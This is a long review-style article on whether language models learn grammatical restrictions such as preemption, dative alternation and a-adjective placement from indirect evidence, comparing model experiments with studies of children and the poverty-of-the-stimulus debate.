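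Guo and colleagues also compared 20 verbs that have a competing form with 20 equally common verbs that don't. The average surprisal difference was 2.36 bits for the verbs with a competitor and 0.91 for the others. The design comes from Robenalt and Goldberg, though Guo and colleagues credit it to a 2015 paper by Winkler and colleagues about how attention affects people's judgements of frequency and duration. Robenalt and Goldberg decided whether a sentence had a competitor by asking people to reword it, whereas Guo and colleagues relied largely on frequency. They counted a verb as having a competitor if one construction made up at least 60% of its relevant uses, and usually as having none if no construction exceeded 45%. A model that had only learned how often each verb takes each construction would also show a larger difference for the verbs with a competitor, so the contrast is weak evidence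 about the role of competition.

The paper also misreports details of the human data. It says the dative judgements came from 500 people making forced choices, but Hawkins and colleagues had 1,011 people using a slider. It says Robenalt and Goldberg's ratings covered 24 causative verbs on a seven-point scale, but their experiment with 108 raters used 28 verbs in several constructions and a five-point scale. The paper's correlations with human judgements depend on these details, though its surprisal figures do not.

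### A gap can grow from either end

Guo and colleagues tested for a causal effect of frequency by further training the smallest GPT-2 model, which had already learned English, on sentences with ten dative verbs. Tripling the frequency of the conventional form increased the surprisal difference by 0.73 bits, while tripling the frequency of the unconventional form reduced it by only 0.29 bits. They interpret this asymmetry as a sign that conventional forms inhibit their competitors, but acknowledge that the model's earlier training, in which conventional forms were already dominant, could also explain it.

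Wang and colleagues have a more basic objection. The surprisal difference depends partly on the conventional sentence, and the extra training used more sentences of that kind. The difference can therefore grow because the conventional sentence has become easier to predict, even if the unconventional one has become no harder.

| Sentence | Surprisal before | After more sentences like "made me laugh" |
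|---|---|---|
| Tommy laughed me | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Tommy made me laugh | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Difference | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The difference has grown by 0.6, which looks like preemption, but "Tommy laughed me" has become *more* probable, so a child whose grammar changed this way would be no closer to giving up the error.

Difference scores can still show whether a model prefers "made me laugh" to "laughed me". They mislead when researchers change how often the model sees one of the two sentences and then attribute the change in score to the other. Leong and Linzen's passive drop has the same weakness in the experiment with the invented verb. They report that sentences with the verb became more probable as the models saw it more often, so the drop probably grew because active sentences gained more than passive ones. Looking at the passive alone wouldn't solve the problem, because any sentence with an unknown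 verb is improbable, and familiarity with the verb will raise the sentence's probability even if the construction is wrong.

### Removing "made her laugh"

Wang and colleagues avoided both problems by using familiar verbs, keeping their frequency equal, and measuring only the unconventional sentence. They trained models from scratch on about 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers, reducing every verb to its basic form so that "laughed" and "laughing" both became "laugh". They chose six verbs that normally take no object: "go", "laugh", "cry", "sleep", "sneeze" and "smile". Models trained on the full corpus already preferred the conventional "Tommy make Mary laugh" to "Tommy laugh Mary".

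For each verb, the researchers made two altered corpora. For "laugh", they removed all 99 periphrastic causatives, such as "made her laugh", from one corpus and 99 other sentences with "laugh" from the other, so that the verb was equally frequent in both. If periphrastic causatives count against "laughed her" more than other sentences with "laugh" do, models trained without them should assign "laughed her" a higher probability than models trained on the other corpus.

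Most of the results were the opposite of what preemption predicts. For example, removing "made her laugh" made "laughed her" less likely. When Wang and colleagues switched to the difference score that Guo and colleagues had used, the results for "go", "laugh" and "sneeze" appeared to show preemption. The conclusion about the same models therefore depended on whether the measure included the sentence whose frequency the researchers had changed.

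Wang and colleagues then removed the periphrastic causatives of *all* verbs, 7,452 sentences in total, and compared the result with that of removing an equal number of other verb uses. This time the removal had a weak effect in the direction that preemption predicts. They call it abstract preemption because the evidence against "laughed her" comes from sentences with many different verbs. Theories of preemption have nearly always assumed that people learn from competing sentences that use the same verb.

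### Why would a competitor help the error?

Wang and colleagues suspect that the models treat "made her laugh" as indirect positive evidence. Verbs such as "boil", "melt" and "move" occur both with a direct object and in periphrastic causatives, so a model can learn that verbs found in one construction tend to occur in the other. Each "made her laugh" makes "laugh" look a little more like "melt". On this view, removing every periphrastic causative removes both the link between the two constructions and the reversed effect.

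A further experiment only partly fits that explanation. Wang and colleagues removed the periphrastic causatives of 174 intransitive verbs but kept those of alternating verbs, so the models could still learn the link from verbs such as "melt". For most of the six verbs, the effect stayed close to that of removing all 7,452 sentences, but for "laugh" it turned negative. Removing sentences such as "made him cough" may therefore weaken the evidence against "laughed her" even when the models can still learn the link.

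They also measured the surprisal of test sentences immediately before and after each training step that included a periphrastic causative with the relevant verb. Preemption predicts that "Tommy make Mary laugh" should become more likely and "Tommy laugh Mary" less likely. Instead, their probabilities tended to rise or fall together. But each step covered 8,192 words and punctuation marks, nearly all of them from other sentences, and the two test sentences share three words. Anything that made "Mary" or "laugh" easier to predict could have made both sentences more likely. Steps without a periphrastic causative would have been a useful comparison.

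A study of datives gives stronger evidence that models learn about a construction from other kinds of sentences. English speakers like to put short phrases before long ones, so they prefer "gave it to the boy who signed up for class" to "gave the boy who signed up for class it". In *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) tested whether models need to see datives to learn this preference. They trained models on about 88 million words with the datives unchanged, altered or missing, and measured how strongly the models' preference for the double-object form depended on length. In the table, more negative numbers mean a stronger preference for putting the shorter phrase first.

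| Datives in the training text | Correlation with relative length |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | −0.43 |
| Each one present in both forms | −0.33 |
| None | −0.24 |
| None, and no other verbs followed by two phrases | −0.22 |
| Each one switched to the other form | 0.03 |

Models that had seen essentially no datives still preferred to put the shorter phrase first. The software used to find datives missed about 2,250 by the researchers' estimate, so they added a similar number in the reversed order. To find the source of the remaining preference, they rearranged the phrases in the non-dative sentences by length. Models trained on text with short phrases first showed the usual preference, which weakened or reversed as long phrases came earlier in the sentences.

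Yao and colleagues' results show why removing a construction from a model's training corpus needn't make the model avoid it. The rest of the corpus still contains evidence about what the construction would look like, and the model can use this evidence without seeing any examples. But the study tested a preference between two acceptable sentences, so it doesn't show how a model learns that one is forbidden.

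### How much weight can the two studies bear?

Guo and colleagues used more models, more verbs and three alternations, but they didn't control most of the models' training data, and their one intervention changed half of the measure it was supposed to affect. Their data support the claim that language models learn how strongly each verb prefers a construction and that these preferences resemble people's, but they don't show that the models learned them from competing sentences. Wang and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on that question because their two corpora differed systematically only in the kind of sentence removed.

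Its results are still fragile. The roughly five million utterances included only 31 periphrastic causatives with "sneeze" and 15 with "smile", so the effects for these verbs depended on very few sentences. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment without reducing words to their basic forms, both effects reversed and became consistent with preemption.

The measure could also mask an effect, because it averages surprisal over all of "Tommy laugh Mary", although only the last word breaks the rule. The phrase "make Tommy laugh" contains "Tommy laugh", so training on such phrases may have made "laugh" easier to predict after a name. That would lower the average even if "Mary" had become harder to predict after "laugh". Measuring surprisal on the object alone would show whether it had become harder to predict.

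The experiment doesn't support entrenchment either. Both corpora had the same number of sentences with each verb, so Wang and colleagues could test whether competing sentences matter more than others, but not whether the total matters. Leong and Linzen varied the total, but with sentences that all competed with the passive.

If the result holds, the models differ from the people who learned Freddie the frog's language and rated "chila kem" lower after hearing a competing phrase with the same meaning. Those people watched an animation with each sentence and could see what Freddie was describing. The models had only the words, and nothing in "Mom made the baby laugh" directly indicates that "laughed the baby" would have described the same event. Wang and colleagues suggest adding information about the situation to the training text, which the recordings of children sometimes include. Some clues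 may already be in the sentences, since Misra and Kim found that the extent of preemption with new dative verbs depended on what was given and to whom.

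## Do models treat new words as people do?

A language model may avoid "\*She donated the museum the paintings" just because "donate" appears thousands of times in its training data and almost never in that pattern. Guo and colleagues tested only verbs that were already in the models' training data, so their results can't show whether a model can apply a restriction to a new word. People can do this. Boyd and Goldberg's participants were reluctant to put "ablim" before a noun even though they had never heard anyone use the word.

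### "The asneld cat"

Bonial, Post and colleagues, in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, gave seven models a similar test, with sentence pairs such as "The asneld cat purred softly on the cushion" and "The cat that was asneld purred softly on the cushion". They matched each invented a-adjective with an invented ordinary adjective, such as "blelming", and also used familiar pairs like "asleep" and "sleeping". Five of the models chose the more natural sentence from each pair, which the researchers presented in both orders. For the other two, the researchers counted the sentence with the lower average surprisal as the model's choice. The table shows how often each model put the adjective before the noun, with Boyd and Goldberg's participants for comparison.

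| | "asleep" type | "sleeping" type | "asneld" type | "blelming" type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 78% | 62% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.5% | 95% | 75% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.5% | 97.5% | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 62.5% | 97.5% | 70% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.5% | 85% | 42.5% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45% | 72.5% | 35% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-32B (surprisal) | 0% | 0% | 75% | 30% |
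| Llama-3.1-8B base (surprisal) | 0% | 5% | 75% | 20% |

People put ordinary adjectives before the noun more often than they do a-adjectives, by 58 points for familiar words and 26 for new ones. GPT-5.4 had a larger gap than people for familiar words, at 72.5 points, but with new words it put a-adjectives before the noun more often, by 10 points. None of the seven models came close to the human gap for new words.

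To check whether the models had failed to notice that "asneld" resembles "asleep", Bonial and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V4-Flash to sort the invented adjectives into a restricted class and an ordinary one. The models were right at least 90% of the time for both classes. The researchers conclude that the models can identify the class but don't apply its restriction to new members. However, a model could sort the words by their first letter, and sorting words on request is different from having a grammatical category that affects which sentences sound natural. The researchers didn't run this test on the other four models.

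### New verbs for selling and hauling

A second experiment tested new verbs in the dative. Each verb first appeared in four sentences that showed roughly what it meant. A baker "blesped a fresh loaf in exchange for two pound coins", so "blesp" is something like "sell", while a conveyor belt "brulmed the boxes across the warehouse floor", so "brulm" is something like "haul". The models then chose between "Sarah brulmed the document to her sister" and "Sarah brulmed her sister the document". Verbs of giving and selling normally allow both forms, but verbs like "pull" and "carry" tend not to allow the second, known as the double object.

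With invented verbs, GPT-4o-mini chose the double-object form 35% of the time for verbs of transfer and 12.5% for verbs of hauling. GPT-5.4 chose it 32.5% and 20% of the time. Both differences are in the direction Bonial and colleagues expected of people, but they are smaller than the same models' differences for familiar verbs (30 and 22.5 points). The other five models had differences of five points or less. DeepSeek V4-Flash chose the double object half the time for both kinds of verb, whether familiar or new. Its results may have nothing to do with the verbs, because it would have scored the same by always picking the first sentence.

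Meaning may explain why the models did a little better with the verbs than with the adjectives. The introductory sentences showed whether somebody came to possess something, but they contained no datives, so the models had no competing form to learn from. Bonial and colleagues don't count the verb experiment as a second test of preemption, because verbs of hauling may resist the double object because of their meaning, and learners then needn't infer the restriction from the absence of that form. They also had no human judgements of these sentences, and took the expected pattern from earlier studies of speech and children's language.

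The paper contrasts these failures with the models' success at interpreting new nouns. People can say "I drank the bottle" when they mean its contents, and the models had to choose whether it was more natural to sip a "glempkit" (introduced as a container) or to chip a "tropmir" (a substance). Two human annotators preferred the first kind of sentence 94% of the time. Qwen3-32B did so 85% of the time and GPT-5.4 75%, but three of the seven models scored between 49% and 55%, close to chance. The contrast therefore holds for only some of the models.

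### How much of the gap is measurement?

Boyd and Goldberg's participants needed the adjective to say which of two animals had moved, whereas the models chose between two written sentences with no second animal to distinguish. Bonial and colleagues acknowledge that rates of production and choice aren't directly comparable, so they compare the gaps instead. But people given the same pairs of sentences might also show a smaller gap, and nobody has tested this.

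The samples are also small, with only 40 choices behind each model percentage. GPT-5.4's reversal is a difference of 30 choices to 26, which could easily be due to chance if the choices were independent. A true gap as large as the human one would still be very unlikely for GPT-5.4. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which leaned 7.5 points in the human direction, the 95% range extends to about 29 points, so the data don't rule out a gap as large as the human one.

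Counting choices by surprisal hid any difference between the two kinds of familiar adjective. The relative clause had the lower average surprisal in nearly every pair, so the adjective was placed before the noun at or near 0% of the time for both kinds. When the researchers compared the size of the surprisal differences instead, both models showed a larger penalty for "the asleep cat" than for "the sleeping cat". They report only the choices for invented words, so the comparison between familiar and invented words uses different measures.

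The spelling of the invented words may also have mattered. "Blelming" ends like a verb, and "the cat that was blelming" sounds like a description of what the cat was doing. That would make a model favour the relative clause for the *ordinary* adjectives, and produce a reversed gap even if it treated "asneld" just as people do. Boyd and Goldberg's ordinary words, such as "chammy" and "slooky", don't have this ending. Surprisal is especially sensitive to which fragments of words usually follow "was", and the two models scored by it had by far the largest reversals, of 45 and 55 points.

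### Is there no signal from absence?

Bonial and colleagues attribute their result to how models learn. Preemption requires a learner to compare what people say with an equivalent sentence they never say, and next-word prediction "provides no direct training signal" for that comparison.

The models do learn something from absence. As *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) and *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) show, every training step lowers the probability of the words that didn't come next, so "asleep" becomes less likely after "the" whenever another word appears there. The results for familiar words confirm that next-word prediction can teach the restriction, since Llama-3.1-8B base was trained only on that task and still penalised "the asleep cat".

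The explanation fits a comparison of whole sentences better than it fits a model that predicts one word at a time. Suppose a model reads "The cat that was asleep purred". Any push against "the asleep cat" must come right after "The", where "cat" appears instead of "asleep". If the model gave "asleep" a probability of 0.01% there, a training step of size 1 lowers its score at that position by 0.0001. Any other sentence that starts with "The cat", such as "The cat that was hungry purred", produces the same push there, because the model predicts the second word before it reaches the relative clause.

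Training may even make the error more likely. When "asleep" appears after "The cat that was", training raises its score there by nearly 1, and some of the increase carries over to other positions. If just 1% carried over to the position after "The", the gain would be about 0.01, a hundred times the loss. This may be why Wang and colleagues found that sentences like "made her laugh" raised the probability of "laughed her".

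The balance changes if the earlier text makes the missing form more probable. After "One cat was awake and the other was asleep", the model might give "asleep" a probability of 2% in the next sentence, and the score for "asleep" would then fall by 0.02 if another word appears instead. A model can therefore receive something close to a preemptive signal, but only when the preceding words make the missing form likely, as a scene does for a child.

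None of this explains why a restriction the models had learned for "asleep" didn't extend to "asneld". "Asneld" never appeared in training, so the result depends on whether a model represents it as similar to "asleep". Boyd and Goldberg's participants had to say the words aloud, which may have made the resemblance obvious. A model receives a new word as a series of fragments that don't necessarily separate the "a-" from the rest. Six of the seven models also had further training after learning to predict text, so the experiment can't show that next-word prediction caused the failure.

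### Learning "pilked" from one sentence

Bonial and colleagues never gave their models a new word in either of the constructions they tested. Misra and Kim gave theirs a new verb in one dative form and then tested the other. Misra and Kim's models were much smaller, with 8.4 million adjustable numbers, and were trained on about 4.2 million words that American adults had said to children up to the age of six. They estimate that this is about 12% of the most that a three-year-old is likely to have heard, although the models were trained on it ten times.

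They set three preconditions before using a model to predict what children might do.

- **Basic grammar.** The candidate models preferred the grammatical sentence in 73% to 79% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.
- **Known dative verbs.** The training text had 26 verbs that appeared in only one dative form. Twelve of them, such as "deliver", allow both forms in adult English, while 14, such as "say", don't. The chosen model was more willing to accept the missing form for the first group, as in "she delivered them the box", than for the second, as in "they said me hello".
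- **Recognising a verb.** The model had to treat the invented word as a verb after learning it.

The second precondition is interesting because the missing form was equally absent for both groups of verbs. Misra and Kim think the models used clues in the surrounding sentences. Frequency may also have contributed, since "say" is much more common than "deliver", which makes the absence of its missing form more informative. The researchers also chose the model's design partly for its performance on this test, so its success is less surprising.

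To teach a model the verb "pilked", they added the word to its vocabulary with random numbers as its representation. They then trained only that representation, for a fixed number of steps, on a single sentence with a short introduction, such as "Do you see Jenny with the ball? Jenny pilked it to a boy with blue pants." After training, they measured the probability the model assigned to sentences in the other form, such as "I pilked you a present".

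The models matched three results from experiments with children. Like Conwell and Demuth's three-year-olds, they extended the new verb more readily from the double-object form to the prepositional form than in the other direction. This difference may not reflect what the models had learned about "pilked", however. The tests for the two directions used different sentences from real conversations, and the prepositional ones may have been easier to predict anyway.

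The second match was with a 2017 study by Arunachalam, in which children understood a new verb in the double-object form better after hearing it in the prepositional form than in the double-object form. The models also gave double-object sentences a higher probability after a prepositional example. A learner who took the absence of a form as strong evidence against it would do the reverse, so one example evidently didn't lead the models to rule out the other form. The third match was that it made no reliable difference whether the thing transferred in the example was a living being. With five training runs, this is weak evidence that the models were insensitive to that distinction.

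### When the other form was the obvious choice

Misra and Kim then used more than 36,000 versions of the example sentence. English speakers tend to put short phrases for things already mentioned before longer phrases for new ones, so they would normally use the double-object form, "Jenny pilked me a ball with stars". If the learner hears "Jenny pilked a ball with stars to me", the speaker didn't use the double-object form where it would be normal, perhaps because the verb doesn't allow it. "Jenny pilked it to a boy with blue pants" provides no such evidence, because the prepositional form is the natural choice.

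The models followed this pattern and were less likely to extend "pilked" to the other form when that form would have suited the example better. Misra and Kim scored each example on how well it fitted the usual order, including whether the recipient was a living being and the thing transferred was not. This score predicted the models' behaviour in both directions better than any of 127 alternatives that reversed some of these preferences.

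This resembles Goldberg's version of preemption more closely than the experiment with "laugh" did, because in that experiment Wang and colleagues had to assume that every periphrastic causative competed with the missing form. It may also have a simpler explanation. A natural example may make "pilked" resemble "gave" and other ordinary dative verbs that appear in both forms, while an odd example may not make it resemble any particular kind of verb. The model would then be less likely to extend the verb to the other form after an odd example, without inferring anything from the speaker's choice. If so, odd examples should also make the verb less likely in new sentences with the *same* form, which preemption doesn't predict.

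Misra and Kim derive two untested predictions about children. The first is that children will extend a new verb more readily after an example with the natural order. The second is that the first phrase after the verb will matter more than the second phrase. In the models, the first phrase's effect was about three times as large. They propose testing both predictions by asking children to match sentences to scenes or to use cartoon faces to rate sentences.

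### A hundred repetitions may not be enough

The success with "pilked" came from a dedicated lesson in which nothing else could change. Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, instead mixed invented words into ordinary text. They trained small models on 16 million words of Wikipedia and inserted sentences with each new word between 0 and 100 times. The models learned by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides, unlike models that predict only the next word.

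The experiment covered seven grammatical patterns, including subject-verb agreement and whether a verb takes an object. For each pattern, the inserted sentence was the test sentence, a sentence with the same structure but different words, or a sentence with a different structure from which a person could work out the answer. Inserting the test sentence generally helped. A sentence with the same structure helped in only about half the patterns, even after 100 repetitions, and a sentence with a different structure rarely helped.

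Two of the patterns bear directly on verbs like "laugh". When models were given a new verb only without an object, as in "each ethic might [verb]", they gradually came to prefer other sentences without one, which looks like learning from absence. But the same thing happened with "every lion hunts what no prey can [verb]", where the verb does have an object, "what", earlier in the sentence. The more often the models were given this pattern, the more they rejected correct sentences with an object after the verb. Oba and colleagues suspect that the models had learned only that no word followed the verb. If so, they did learn from an absence, but not one that an English speaker would take as evidence that the verb has no object.

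The researchers also compared artificial labels with invented words that look like English. Before any exposure, models chose the right agreement between noun and verb 62% of the time with plain labels, 83% when plural labels ended in "-s", and 85% to 87% with English-looking words. A model can thus choose correctly because it recognizes familiar pieces of a new word, without having learned anything about the word. Familiar pieces might equally lead it to a wrong answer, as "-ing" may have done in "blelming".

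### Exposure, direction and retreat

People seem to need very few examples of a new word, but they start with much more knowledge of other words. Six sentences were enough to make Boyd and Goldberg's participants much more cautious with "ablim". Bonial and colleagues didn't give their seven models any such sentences, so nobody knows whether the models would have responded. Misra and Kim's models changed after one sentence, but only by training on it repeatedly. Oba and colleagues' models often learned nothing useful from 100 repetitions. Children usually also see what is happening each time they hear a new verb.

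Whether models generalise to new words in the same direction as people depends on the construction. The small models trained on speech to children extended "pilked" in the same direction as three-year-olds. With a-adjectives, people extended the restriction to new words, while the larger models mostly treated the two kinds of new word alike or reversed the difference. No study has given the small and larger models the same task, so these results don't show that the small models learn better.

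Retreat from overgeneralization is the hardest part to compare. Children are cautious with new verbs at two and freer with them from about three, and they later give up errors with verbs they have heard often. Misra and Kim examined only fully trained models, so their results don't show whether a model passes through similar stages. Leong and Linzen varied how often models saw an invented verb, but their difference score can't show whether the passive itself became less likely. The clearest case of models abandoning a pattern for a new word comes from Oba and colleagues' experiment, where the abandoned pattern was correct.

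## What do the models show about innate biases?

Leong and Linzen's models learned that the verb "last" generally can't be used in the passive, from text with not many more words than a 13-year-old may have heard. The models had no built-in rule about passives, or even built-in categories of noun and verb. If such a model can learn a restriction from the evidence a child has, children don't need innate grammar to learn it.

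- The model starts without innate grammar or anything equivalent to it.
- Its evidence is no more plentiful or informative than a child's.
- It really acquires the restriction.

Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman argued in 2022 that a model with no significant advantage over children could provide a proof of concept that something is learnable in conditions like a child's. This would not establish that children actually learn it, because a child might be born with a rule that she could also have learned.

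Some writers draw much stronger conclusions. Piantadosi argues in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* that the success of large models "undermines virtually every strong claim for the innateness of language". Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald took a middle position in 2025. They see the models as proofs of concept for theories in which people learn grammar from usage, but not as replacements for theories of linguistic structure.

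### More words than a child, and less of everything else

The most familiar objection is that large models train on so much text that their success shows little about children. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, point out that people learn language without needing nearly as much. If a child hears 11 million words a year, GPT-2's training text amounts to about 730 years of listening and GPT-3's to about 10,300.

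Researchers can avoid this problem by training smaller models on less text. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Xiulin Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how many words children hear by age five, which range from 6 to 60 million. But word counts understate a model's exposure, because training usually repeats the same text many times, whereas a child hears most sentences once.

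In other ways, the models have less to learn from than children do. A model trained on text gets no tone of voice, no touch and no scene to look at, and nobody responds to it. Yang and colleagues note that blind children learn language, so sight isn't essential, but blind children still have touch, voices and conversation.

### What does a transformer start with?

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes each word using all the words before it. The design has no built-in categories such as noun or verb, but nobody knows whether it favors some of the grammars a learner might consider over others. Engineers spent years looking for networks that predict text well, so any relevant biases in the design probably help with language.

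Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro question the comparison with children on other grounds, arguing that training a model is more like evolution than learning. If so, the trained model corresponds to a newborn with a long evolutionary history, and its abilities don't show what a child could learn without that inheritance. The analogy is weak for a restriction on a single verb such as "donate", though, because evolution can't have prepared anyone for a particular English verb, whereas the model's training text is full of English.

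Models can also acquire biases as they learn. Warstadt (2023) summarises experiments with examples that fitted both a superficial rule and a linguistic one. Networks trained only on those examples usually adopted the superficial rule, but networks first trained on ordinary text usually adopted the linguistic one. The second group therefore probably learned its preference. But the ordinary text may have contained examples that directly showed which rule was correct, in which case the networks didn't need a general preference for linguistic rules.

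### How often does a model have to be right?

Yang and colleagues tested four patterns that linguists have often cited as evidence for innate grammar. The first is verb fronting in questions such as "Will the man who did read the book leave?", where a learner might move the wrong verb to the front. The second is the choice of "herself" over "himself" in "The boy said the girl likes herself". The third is islands, which are structures that a question word can't move out of. The fourth is the limit on contracting "want to", which rules out "\*Who do you wanna laugh?"

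The transformers were trained mostly on transcribed speech, with the few sentences that directly show the correct patterns removed. The models then chose between a good and a bad sentence in each pair, so guessing would score 50%. The table compares them with children in earlier studies. The 100-million-word text was unfiltered, and the children's figures for islands cover only one of the three types the models were tested on.

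| | 10 million words | 50 million | 100 million | Younger children | Older children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2% | 72.2% | 81.5% | 55.3% (age 3–4) | 92.5% (4–5) |
| Questions | 55.7% | 53.8% | 51.9% | 38% (3–4½) | 80% (4½–6) |
| "Herself" and "himself" | 52.8% | 65.1% | 73.1% | 57.5% (4–4½) | 89.4% (6–6½) |
| "Wanna" | 77.7% | 84.9% | 92.1% | – | – |

Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can generalise from as little as 10 million words without direct examples, since all four scores for that amount of text are significantly above chance. They are right, but a score of 52.8% shows very little knowledge. A child with that score on "herself" would be guessing nearly every time. The models also got slightly worse at questions as the amount of text grew, while children improve greatly in about a year. The children had to speak or act out sentences, so their percentages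 aren't directly comparable with the models', but the trends can be compared.

A model can also score well without learning the restriction being tested. On the "wanna" sentences, a program that tracks only sequences of up to five words scored 77.4% after training on 10 million words, almost the same as the transformer. A learner can reject "Who do you wanna laugh" simply because it is an improbable string of words.

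The learner's design also matters. After training on the same 100 million words, an older kind of network called an LSTM chose the right question only 45.1% of the time but did slightly better than the transformer with "herself". Because the training text was identical, the two designs must favour different generalisations, so neither is a neutral measure of what the text contains.

### "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon"

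The most direct dispute about innateness is over islands. In "I know who you talked with yesterday", the word "who" is connected to a gap after "with". Ethan Wilcox, Richard Futrell and Roger Levy reported that several networks learn this connection and also learn that islands, which are certain sentence structures, block it. They concluded that children could learn the same pattern without innate knowledge of islands.

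Lan, Chemla and Katzir, in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, replied with sentences in which a second gap makes an otherwise impossible gap acceptable. "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon" is grammatical and has gaps after "to" and "annoy". Filling the second gap with "you" gives "\*I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon", which is ungrammatical because the remaining gap is inside the subject, "John's talking to", which is an island. Linguists call the gap in the subject a parasitic gap. Adding "you" after "annoy" also makes "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon" ungrammatical.

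They generated 8,064 sets of sentences of the first type and 6,624 of the second, and tested seven models. A model succeeded if, after "is going to annoy", it gave "soon" even a slightly higher probability than "you". GPT-3 succeeded on 40.9% of the sets with parasitic gaps and 71.6% of those with "and". No other model exceeded 18.1% on parasitic gaps or 30.1% on sentences with "and".

The models may have learned the pattern but still given "you" a high probability after "annoy" because "annoy you" is a common phrase. To allow for this, Lan and colleagues added sentences such as "I know that John's talking to Mary is going to annoy you soon", where "you" is correct. A model now succeeded if the probability it gave "soon", relative to "you", was higher in the sentence with "who" than in the one with "that", even if "you" was still more probable in both. Most scores rose, but only GPT-3 and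 GPT-J, which had the most training text, did convincingly well. A transformer trained on Wikipedia, with about eight years' worth of words, scored 14.4% on parasitic gaps and 56.7% on the sentences with "and".

These failures might only show that the transformer was a poor learner, so Lan and colleagues retrained it with 200 additional artificial sentences for the construction they were testing. On the more lenient test, its scores rose to 65.5% and 97.2%. They infer that the model could have learned much more from Wikipedia if the evidence had been there. If a child's evidence is equally poor and people still learn the pattern, people probably have an innate bias towards it. Lan and colleagues call this conclusion tentative and leave open whether the bias is specific to language.

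### Why failure is hard to interpret

Lan and colleagues have a good case against Wilcox, Futrell and Levy, whose claim required models to succeed. The models' failure is much weaker evidence for Lan and colleagues' own conclusion that humans have innate biases.

The retraining may have taught the model something simpler than parasitic gaps. One sample training sentence is "I know who John's friendship with will annoy soon", and the test sentences also contain "annoy soon" after "who". Lan and colleagues admit in a footnote that a model could pass the lenient test by associating "who" with "soon" and "that" with "you". On the stricter test, the retrained model still chose correctly for only 5.3% of parasitic gaps.

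Even genuine improvement wouldn't show that the original text lacked the evidence. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* describes a study by researchers at Anthropic, Stanford and elsewhere, in which small models sometimes failed to learn rare tasks reliably even after extremely long training. Making those tasks more frequent in the training data may help. A small model might therefore need 200 extra examples to learn what a better learner could learn from the existing ones.

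The comparison with people also needs more data. Lan and colleagues treat English speakers' judgements of these sentences as clear, but they measured only models. A person who has just read "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy" might also expect "you" next, and might accept "soon" only after working out the whole sentence. Unless researchers know when children learn the pattern, they can't say how many years of input to give the models. An acquisition reading group shares the aim of finding out what a general learner could extract from speech, but its blog post, *Some thoughts on Lan et al. 2024* (2025), raises doubts about how to interpret the models' results.

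If the problem is a missing bias, adding the right one should help. Yang and colleagues tested three biases in small transformers trained on 10 million words. They first trained one group of models on strings of nested brackets, which might prepare a learner for phrases inside phrases. For another group, they used the grammatical structure of each training sentence to guide which words the model connected. A third group initially gave more weight to nearby words, as a child with a short memory might, and gradually used more of the context.

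The second and third biases improved scores on broad tests of grammar, but none of the three consistently helped with the four disputed patterns. Guidance about sentence structure helped most with questions and "herself", while brackets combined with the short memory helped with islands. These results show that we can't tell what the models lack just from a gap between them and children. The results don't rule out innate biases, since the researchers tried only a few versions of each.

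The models may instead lack access to what sentences describe, as Wang and colleagues' models did. Lan and colleagues think meaning is unlikely to matter for parasitic gaps because the retrained model improved from text alone. This argument depends on the strength of the retraining result, and it doesn't apply to verbs, whose restrictions are much more closely tied to meaning.

If a model learns the restriction without an unfair advantage, there is at least one way to learn it. A failure is less informative, because a model with a different design, more training or a view of the scene might still succeed.

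### "A beautiful five days"

Researchers can also ask which sentences a successful model learned from. "A beautiful five days" is an odd phrase, since "a" normally goes with a singular noun. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, trained models on a 100-million-word corpus in which 2,448 of the 11.5 million utterances contained such phrases. They then trained new models on the corpus without those utterances.

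To pass a test item, a model had to score the correct phrase above four altered versions, including "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". The original models passed about 70% of the items. Those trained without any examples of the construction still passed 47%, well above the 20% expected from a model that scored the five phrases at random. The paper puts chance at 6.25% because it treats the four comparisons as independent, but they all involve the same correct phrase. Programs that tracked sequences of two or four words passed no items.

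The software could have missed a few examples, so the researchers checked whether a few would be enough. They replaced 300 of the phrases with a scrambled version. The models' scores hardly changed on either the real phrase or the scrambled one.

To find the source of the models' knowledge, they then removed related sentences as well. English speakers often treat a measured quantity as a single thing, as in "a few days" or "six months is a long time". Without sentences of this kind, models that had never seen phrases like "a beautiful five days" gave them a probability 36.5% lower on average. Removing a larger number of random sentences had less effect. Surprisingly, so did removing phrases like "the beautiful five days", which look more like the missing phrases. The sentences about measured quantities were therefore indirect positive evidence that helped the models accept a form they had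 never encountered.

The models also learned a restriction in this way. People dislike "\*a blue five pencils", because colours describe each pencil separately rather than the group. Models trained without any examples of the construction showed the same preference. They can't have learned it from the absence of colours in the construction, because their training data contained no examples of it with any adjective. They must have learned it from other sentences, perhaps those that show which adjectives can describe a quantity.

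### Sixty thousand influential sentences

Misra and Mahowald had to guess which sentences were relevant before testing their guesses. In *Filtered Corpus Training* (2024), Patil and colleagues tested a wider range of grammatical patterns. They removed direct examples of 15 patterns from the training data, one at a time. The models generally lost little accuracy, so they must have learned the patterns from other sentences, but the experiment didn't identify which ones.

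Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, searched for those sentences without guessing. For each of the same 15 patterns, they estimated how much a model's error on pairs of good and bad sentences would rise if training sentence $i$ had been missing:

$$\frac{1}{N}\,q^{\top}H^{-1}g_i.$$

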